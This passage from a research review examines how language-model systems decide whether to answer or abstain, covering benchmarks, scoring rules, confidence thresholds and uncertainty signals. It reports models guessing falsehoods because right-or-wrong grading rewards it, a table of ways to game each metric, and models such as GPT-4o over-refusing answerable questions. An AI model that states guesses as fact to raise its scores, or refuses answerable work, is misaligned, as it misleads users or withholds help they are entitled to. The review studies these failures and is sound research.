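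Joren and colleagues therefore advise against treating insufficient text alone as a reason to abstain. They fed the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence in its answer into a small statistical model that predicts whether the answer is wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. For most models and datasets, the share of given answers that were correct was 2–10% higher than when using confidence alone. For a weaker model on MuSiQue, the sufficiency label made no difference.

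### Naming what is wrong with the text

Missing information is only one reason a text can fail to support an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer from the given text and damaged either the question or the text, using 176 methods in six groups. Some methods create contradictions, such as giving a company's revenue as $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another. Others make the question and the text differ in level of detail, for instance by asking for a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries. The other groups cover missing facts, ambiguity, false premises and requests for opinions.

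Each recipe also has one of three strengths. At the lowest strength, the flaw is slight and a careful reader can still answer, so a model that abstains is too cautious. At the other two, the model should abstain. Four language models made the damaged versions, and the researchers kept only the versions that all four approved. A human expert then checked 180 cases from each of the two resulting tests and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

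The models had to either answer or return a code for the specific flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, returning the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for one. With several documents, its rate was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Letting Claude reason longer before replying added less than one percentage point on the single-document test.

These figures understate how often the models abstained when they should have, because abstaining for the wrong reason counts as a failure. With a single document, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases that called for it, although it often gave the wrong reason. It also abstained on more than 60% of the answerable questions, which was a larger problem. Models that missed fewer necessary abstentions tended to make more unnecessary ones. When models abstained, they overused the code for missing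 information, often choosing it for ambiguous questions and mismatches in detail. A wrong code matters if the system acts on it, because these flaws need different remedies.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

A system that can search may go on searching instead of abstaining, even when no search could find the answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They paired each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar length and meaning. For example, a model should abstain when asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" because Georgia could be the country or the American state, but the paired question specifies the country. Nine language models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

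With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. For most of these models, then, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones. It also roughly doubled the computation needed per correct response.

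The content of the search results affected whether models abstained more than the act of searching did. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by stating that something is unknown. For unanswerable questions, models abstained 16–20% of the time when the search returned only documents that misleadingly seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when it returned only documents indicating there was none. But documents indicating there was no answer made up only 13–22% of the results, since people seldom write about what is unknown.

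Adding such documents to the collection raised abstention on unanswerable questions by only 3.6 percentage points in the six models tested. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention more, from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%.

### Testing whether the answer follows the text

A model may also answer from its training data when the text doesn't support the answer. That answer may be out of date, and a user who sees documents beside it will probably assume it came from them. Neither the model's confidence nor a check of whether the text contains the answer directly shows the answer's source.

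*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the names in a question and its retrieved text to test whether the model's answer comes from the text or from memory. Suppose the question is who runs P&G, and the text discusses the company's products without naming its chief executive. The model gives a name from memory. The system then replaces P&G with an invented company in both the question and the text, and asks again. The model has learned nothing about the invented company, so it can no longer produce the name. If the text had named the chief executive, the system would have replaced that name too, say with "Elian Voss". A model that relied on the text would then answer "Elian Voss", and the system could change this back to the original name and find that the two answers agree.

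The system repeats the test with three sets of invented names and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the three translated answers agree with it. In one case, the question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, and the text said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model first answered "winger". With invented names, it gave that answer once and replied twice that there was no information, so the system abstained.

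The researchers compared the method with several others, including one that abstains when a model scores the text as insufficient. These are the abstention rates with GPT-5.1 on three datasets. A good system would rarely abstain on HotpotQA and MIRAGE, where the questions are answerable, and always abstain on FaithEval, where none are.

| Method | HotpotQA | MIRAGE | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
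| Asking the model directly | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Abstaining if the text seems insufficient | 14.3% | 49.6% | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 0.3% | 0.5% | 70.1% |

Twin Worlds identified about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency check and almost never abstained on answerable ones. The gain was smaller on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a third of the claims lack enough evidence. Accuracy there was 65.5%, compared with 62.6% for asking directly and 66.9% for the best competing method.

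Nguyen and colleagues also report that Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of 200 difficult unanswerable questions, while the sufficiency check abstained on 11%. The comparison is biased against the sufficiency check because the researchers chose questions that it had favoured answering. It still shows that changing the names can catch errors that the sufficiency check misses.

Another experiment supports the idea that the method works by blocking memory. GPT-5.1's answers followed the invented names 80% of the time when the text supported the answer and 22% when it didn't. With other real names instead, the figures were 69% and 48%, presumably because the model had also memorized information about those names.

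The method needs names to replace, so it doesn't suit mathematics or instructions. It replaces dates and the names of people, organisations and places, but not the titles of works. So if we asked who wrote Second Corinthians and gave the model only the sentence about the eighth book of the New Testament, it could probably still answer "Paul" from memory every time, and the system would accept the answer. The method also seems less suited to catching plain misreading, since a model that misunderstands a sentence may misunderstand it in the same way whatever the names are.

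### Written questions and natural ones

People or programs deliberately made most of the unanswerable questions in these tests, and may have left clues in them. A system could learn to treat a swapped date or an out-of-place "never" as a sign that a question is unanswerable, and then score well without checking whether the text contains the answer.

Questions made by programs do carry this risk. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the same systems on two kinds of automatic examples. For the first, a program changed names and numbers in answerable questions or replaced words with their opposites. The best system scored 89.6 on these, compared with 67.6 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0. For the second, a program paired questions with different paragraphs from the same article, and the best score was 83.0. The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions evidently left fewer easy clues,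 but they used some of the same tricks. In a sample of 100 of their questions, 21 had a swapped name, number or date, 20 relied on an opposite, and 9 relied on adding or removing a negation. Another 7 were actually answerable.

Training on written questions may also prepare a system poorly for other settings. When Lajewska and Balog added examples from SQuAD 2.0 to their training data, their system became better at judging single sentences, but its accuracy over three passages fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. They suspect that SQuAD's short answers, which usually fit within one sentence, made the system overlook longer ones. This explanation concerns the kind of answer, so it isn't evidence that the questions contain clues. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial flaws may not capture how messy real documents are, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't come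 from real search logs.

Unanswerable questions that arise naturally can be mislabeled. For NewsQA, crowd workers wrote questions after seeing only a summary of a news article. Of these questions, 9.5% were labeled as having no answer in the full article, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of these labels were wrong. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), the unanswerable questions in datasets before SQuAD 2.0 were mostly noise. This is partly true of NewsQA but not of WikiQA, whose questions came from people using a search engine.

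The larger datasets that Joren and colleagues used are closer to real search conditions because the gaps in the texts were accidental, although researchers had written many of the questions. Gemini rated the text insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, even though these came from the part of the dataset that its makers consider answerable. The figure was 22.6% for FreshQA, where people had picked web pages to support each answer. When the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, so this failure isn't limited to trick questions.

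These accidental gaps are also less clear-cut than the deliberate ones. A text may contain two of the three facts needed to answer a question, and the model may know the third. Lajewska and Balog suggest replacing the yes-or-no label with a scale that includes "partially answerable", but they knew of no dataset of search questions labeled this way.

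## When answering is worth the risk, and how abstention is scored

A system that has two of the three facts it needs may still guess the third correctly. Whether it should answer depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns r points. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. The system should answer when this is more than r:

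p − (1 − p)L > r

p(1 + L) > r + L

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

The threshold for answering is the difference in score between abstaining and a wrong answer, divided by the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns nothing, the threshold is 3/4, so the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how scoring instructions affect language models, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and takes away 1 point for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%.

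If L and r are both zero, as in an exam that gives marks only for right answers, the threshold is zero. Guessing then never scores worse than leaving a blank, and it scores better on average if the guess has any chance of being right.

The rule is much older than language models and comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts scanned characters, for example, might reject the ones it can't classify with confidence. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and worked out how the error rate depends on how often the system rejects.

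Researchers write the rule on different scales, which can make equivalent scoring schemes look unrelated. These three all have a threshold of 75%:

| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both shifted | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every entry in the second row gives the third row, and multiplying the third row by 4 gives the first. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the scale in the third row, where the average gain from answering is p minus the threshold.

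### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only an estimate. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and a system reports 80% confidence in a group of answers of which only 60% are right. It gives them all and loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, when abstaining would have scored zero. If it instead reports 70% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, it abstains and misses out on an average of 0.6 points per answer.

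The rule therefore depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. A question-answering system that was overconfident about dates but not about names could use a higher threshold for dates.

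Another remedy is to correct the confidence estimates. If answers with a stated confidence of 80% turn out to be right 60% of the time on a set of test questions, the developer can treat a stated confidence of 80% as 60% from then on.

Calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which questions to answer. A system that gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. But any confidence threshold makes it answer all the questions or none, because its confidence is the same whether it's right or wrong.

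### When errors differ in cost, or silence has a price

The formula applies the same penalty to every error. But some wrong answers do more harm than others, so the system should weigh each possible error by its own penalty.

Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves, and the system thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 23:10 and a 40% chance that it is 22:40. If the system says 23:10 and the train leaves at 22:40, the user is stranded, which we can score as −10. If it says 22:40 and the train leaves at 23:10, the user waits half an hour, which we can score as −0.5. A right answer is still worth 1 and abstaining 0:

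| Reply | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 23:10 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 |
| 22:40 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 |

The best reply is 22:40, although it is probably wrong. If every error carried the same penalty, the best answer would always be the most likely one, and the only decision left would be whether to give it.

Abstaining can also waste the user's time or require paying a person to take over the question. In that case r is negative. If an error loses 3 points and an abstention loses 1, the threshold falls from 75% to (−1 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 50%. If an abstention loses as many points as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

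### Coverage and selective risk

The rule requires a numerical estimate of the harm of a wrong answer. Developers who can't make one can instead look at how the error rate changes as a system abstains more.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave this approach its standard definitions. They describe a system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to return it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

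Consider two systems that face the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 63 right and 7 wrong and abstains on 30. To keep the comparison simple, let B be the same model as A with a threshold added, so that B withholds the 30 answers in which the model is least confident. A stricter threshold might leave only 40 answers, of which 39 are right (all these numbers are invented):

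| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 (A) | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| The 70 most confident (B) | 63 | 7 | 70% | 10% |
| The 40 most confident | 39 | 1 | 40% | 2.5% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and the three rows are points on it. The curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its correctness, the curve would be flat. The 70 most confident answers would then include about 21 wrong ones, so the risk would still be 30%.

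*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two ways for a developer to choose a point on the curve. The developer can set a penalty and let the decision rule determine the threshold, or cap the selective risk and have the system answer as many questions as the cap allows. A 10% cap allows B's 70 answers, while a 5% cap allows fewer than 70 but at least the 40 in the last row.

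El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied whether a system can guarantee zero risk. It can do so trivially by abstaining on everything, so the problem is to keep the guarantee while still answering something. Their system answers only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. Suppose a system has to learn a whole-number cutoff from 1 to 10, at or above which a number counts as "large". It has seen that 3 is not large and that 7 is, so the cutoff could be 4, 5, 6 or 7. All four make 9 large, so the system can safely answer for 9. It abstains on 5, which is large only if the cutoff is 4 or 5.

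When there are finitely many possible rules and one of them is exactly right, this strategy never makes an error, and the share of cases it rejects shrinks towards zero with more examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this guarantee doesn't hold in general when there are infinitely many rules. For some kinds of data, a system that must never be wrong has to reject everything. Developers of a language model don't have a list of rules that includes one that answers every question correctly, so they have to estimate the risk from test questions.

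### The penalty at which abstaining wins

Out of 100 questions, system A answers 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, while system B answers 63 correctly and 7 incorrectly and leaves 30 unanswered. A has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 70% to B's 63%. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 70 − 30L and B scores 63 − 7L. The scores are equal when L = 7/23, so B scores higher when the penalty exceeds about 0.30.

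| Penalty | Threshold | A (100 answers) | B (70 answers) | 40 answers | No answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 63 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 23% | 61 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 42 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The crossing point follows from the decision rule. A and B differ only on the 30 questions that B declines. A gets 7 of these right, or 23%, so answering them is worthwhile only if the threshold is below 23%, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.30.

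By the same reasoning, B answers too often when the penalty for a wrong answer is above 4, and the stricter version scores higher. Of the 30 answers that B gives and the stricter version withholds, 24 are right, or 80%, which is the threshold for a penalty of 4. At a penalty of 9, B scores no better than a system that never answers, even though 90% of its answers are right.

Two OpenAI models differed much as A and B do in an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini has higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is above about 0.08. With a penalty of 1, both score below the zero that a system would get by never answering. The figures come from *Evaluating large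 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature* that argues for changing how researchers grade language models.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

The article revises an earlier paper by the same four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI. In that paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined why language models state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

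The first half of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Because the model assigns probabilities to statements, it can also be used to classify them, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above some cutoff. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate in this classification, apart from correction terms that are usually small. So if the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, it will produce false ones.

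Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. A model can learn a person's birthday only from text that mentions it, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

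Kalai and colleagues point out that some systems can avoid hallucinating. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question those can't answer and never state a falsehood. Their proof covers pretrained models whose probabilities match the training text. Later training can weaken that match, so they needed another explanation for why hallucinations persist afterward.

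That explanation is grading. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. In any such exam, some guess has a better expected score than a blank, whatever the student believes about the answers. Developers choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, so a method that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can appear to make it worse.

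They examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Two of these, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams without that option, and a third, SWE-bench, checks whether a software patch passes its tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An "I don't know" might therefore score below a reply with some invented facts.

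Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the collections behind the leaderboards include some tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer. But most people see only the leaderboards, and the survey shows that nearly all of their tests reward guessing.

It is less clear how much of the guessing this causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to guess, but don't separate them by experiment. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than an older model on SimpleQA's accuracy measure, which shows that the incentive can be resisted.

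OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Improving accuracy therefore won't make the problem disappear. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search fails.

### Stating the threshold in the question

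Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The prompt would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting L = t/(1 − t) and r = 0 into the decision rule gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper) and 9 for 90%. A target of zero is ordinary accuracy scoring, and the instruction would then be to make a best guess.

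Kalai and colleagues note that the American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, as have some entrance exams in India. They propose telling the model the penalty, as the students were told. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high and a bold one when it is low, so neither is best in general. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to it and score best at every level. They also want stated penalties in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because separate tests for hallucination have had little influence.

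The *Nature* version tests the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. The researchers wanted to know which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score without and with the safeguard. In the "stated" columns, the prompt included the scoring rule.

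| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

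The first column supports the main complaint, since the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. The second shows that a penalty fixes this even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the rule in the prompt also helped, most clearly in the models without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks because its small gains come from a second attempt at answering, not from abstaining. When there was no penalty, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that picks the better of two answers.

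Stating the rule can also make accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge. When the prompt told both small OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had evidently been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

### Objections to confidence targets

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects that users would not put up with an assistant that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their queries, which it calls a conservative estimate based on the research. But Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how many real queries a model would have to decline, and their 20% figure for birthdays is a hypothetical example about pretrained models. The underlying objection is that abstaining has drawbacks for the company and its users. The decision rule can include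 a penalty for abstaining, which lowers the threshold for answering but doesn't usually bring it to zero.

The *Nature* version also concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly in a test and still guess when none is given. Hidden penalties are better for measuring what a product does by default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies them to commercial systems that answer from a document collection. Without telling the systems, it subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 80%.

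With a hidden penalty, somebody still has to decide how bad an error is, and people may disagree. Stating the target in the prompt avoids this disagreement, because the model only has to follow that number, however arbitrary it is.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal works only if models can adjust to the target. In the *Nature* test, all four models abstained more often as the target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

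Small models seem to hardly adjust how often they abstain when the target changes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions. With a target of 75%, every version scored below a system that never answers. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at that target from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target.

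So a model can abstain often under a stated target without following the target. Moon suggests checking two conditions that any model with fixed beliefs must meet if it follows the rule. It can't answer more questions when the target rises, and it can't answer a question at a high target that it declined at a lower one. Without the added line, the 12 versions broke the second condition on 13.5% of questions on average, and one broke it on 40%.

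One possible reason is that the models can't accurately estimate how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. The target still made very little difference. Some models partly relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the cause. But it suggests that better estimates alone wouldn't be enough for these models.

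Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a calibrated probability, and let a program decide whether to answer. This system answered less often as the target rose, as it should under the rule, with 46% of questions answered at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" line at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. The calibration also didn't always carry over to new material. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another that covers both famous and obscure subjects, the system scored worse at a target of 75% than it would have by never answering.

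Moon tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so the results don't contradict those in *Nature*. In other studies, larger models fell between these two sets of results. According to Moon, an earlier study found that GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also stated the penalty for errors in the prompt, and Moon reports that abstention barely changed as the penalty grew.

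### How to game each measure

Two more measures apply to the abstentions themselves. Abstention recall is the share of questions warranting abstention on which the system abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted. For A and B, we can count abstention as warranted if the model's answer would be wrong. This is true of 30 questions, and B abstains on 23 of them, so its recall is 77%. Its precision is also 77%, because it happens to abstain 30 times in total. The other 7 abstentions are over-abstention, since the model would have been right.

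A system can do well on almost any single measure by behaving in a useless way:

| Measure | A | B | Never answers | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 63% | 0% | Guess whenever unsure |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 0% | Answer everything, however badly |
| Selective risk | 30% | 10% | Undefined | Answer only the easiest question |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 77% | 100% | Always abstain |
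| Abstention precision | Undefined | 77% | 30% | Abstain once, on the most hopeless question |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 42 | 0 | Always abstain, if rivals score below zero |

A pair of measures is harder to game than a single one. A system that always abstains gets perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of questions that called for abstention. That share can still be high if most of the test questions are unanswerable. Coverage and selective risk together are better still, because readers can use them to work out the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and then apply any penalty they choose. But these two measures don't show whether the system was right to abstain. To check that, researchers have to make it answer the questions it declined, or use questions they know to be unanswerable.

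Under the question-level F1 that researchers used for sentence selection, a system that never answers scores zero, but the metric can favour one that always answers.

A penalised score discourages both answering everything and answering nothing if the penalty fits the use, but some scales still give a high score to a system that never answers. At a target of 90%, such a system scores 0 on the scale that penalises errors and 0.90 on the scale that rewards abstaining. A system that gives 10 right answers, no wrong ones and 90 abstentions scores 0.10 on the first scale and 0.91 on the second, so on the second scale it looks barely more useful than a system that never answers. Moon avoids this problem by reporting how far each system scores above one that always abstains.

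Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, can also mislead. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, reports it alongside accuracy. The *Nature* version notes that a model that always gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always gives a right answer with 0% confidence has the worst possible. The risk-coverage curve has a different limitation. It tests whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but doesn't require the model to choose a threshold for abstaining, so a model can have an excellent curve and still answer every question.

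To compute any of these measures except calibration error, graders must also mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. A reply like "Probably 1938, but I'm not certain" gives an answer but also admits doubt. If graders count it as an answer, the model gets no credit for the warning, but if they count it as an abstention, the model can avoid the penalty for wrong answers by hedging every guess.

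## Signals that a language model does not know the answer

To apply its threshold, a system needs an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Developers can base this estimate on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, on how closely repeated answers agree, or on the model's response when asked to assess its own answer.

Researchers mostly test these signals with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a model that reported 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would still score 1.

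### The probability of the words

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the answer is a single letter, so that letter's probability is the model's probability for the option.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided they saw all the options before choosing. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. This matters for answer triggering because a system has to choose "none of the above" when no candidate is right.

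An answer's probability is harder to use as a signal for open questions because one answer has many phrasings. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.3 to "The capital of France is Paris". All of the probability is on the same answer, yet no single phrasing has more than 0.4. Long answers also get low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for phrasing.

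### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Varying answers suggest that a model is guessing, because a model that has learned a fact should give it nearly every time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different dates when asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure with three steps. The model answers the question ten times. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The system then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

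semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a group, which in the simplest version is its share of the answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times for Christoph Schlingensief's occupation and answers "film director" seven times, "painter" twice and "composer" once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

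Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. Those models are now several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and that it depends on sensible grouping. In one case, it flagged a correct answer as doubtful because some replies gave a full date and others only the year.

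The first limit looks more serious in newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models on seven datasets. All of a model's answers fell into one group, making the entropy zero, for 39% to 99% of the questions it got wrong, depending on the dataset. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on six of the datasets. The signal in the last column is how much the average probability of an answer's words varied among repeated answers.

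| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |

Some of the failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the overall similarity of their texts instead of checking whether each implied the other, and two cheque amounts that differ by one digit look almost identical by that measure. The "graded similarity" column supports this explanation, since it uses the same similarities without grouping the answers and does far better on cheques and financial summaries. Word probabilities can help with such errors because the model may assign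 a lower probability to the one digit that matters. But no signal was best everywhere, and all three miss a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability each time.

Giving different answers to the same question doesn't always mean that a model doesn't know the answer. When asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, a model may answer 6 or 12, and both can be right because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

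Semantic entropy is weakest at detecting unanswerable questions, the task most relevant here. Farquhar and colleagues excluded SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions from their tests because those questions were designed to induce mistakes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did include such questions and reported an average AUROC for semantic entropy of about 0.53 across ten models, barely above chance. Entropy is zero whether a model wrongly answers "Bald Eagle Protection Act" in all ten samples or replies "I don't know" in all ten.

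A developer can also use the share of the most common answer as a confidence level. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 answers per question in more than 650 experiments. Models that had only been pretrained, even the smallest, were well calibrated as long as they answered directly. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which penalises a model for giving the wrong probabilities to text. If answers with a 70% share were right only 60% of the time, making them less likely would reduce the penalty, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

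The explanation requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It can't do this when it reasons step by step, because it doesn't have the result until it has done the working. Pretrained models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but might make up only, say, 60% of the answers they gave. Models trained on rewards or preferences were typically overconfident, because this training no longer penalises wrong probabilities. Assistants have generally had such training and often reason before answering, so developers can't assume that the share of samples giving an answer matches its chance of being right.

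### Confidence in words

The simplest way to get a signal is to give the model the question and the answer and ask it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This requires no access to probabilities and no repeated answers, but nothing in pretraining makes the score match how often the model is right.

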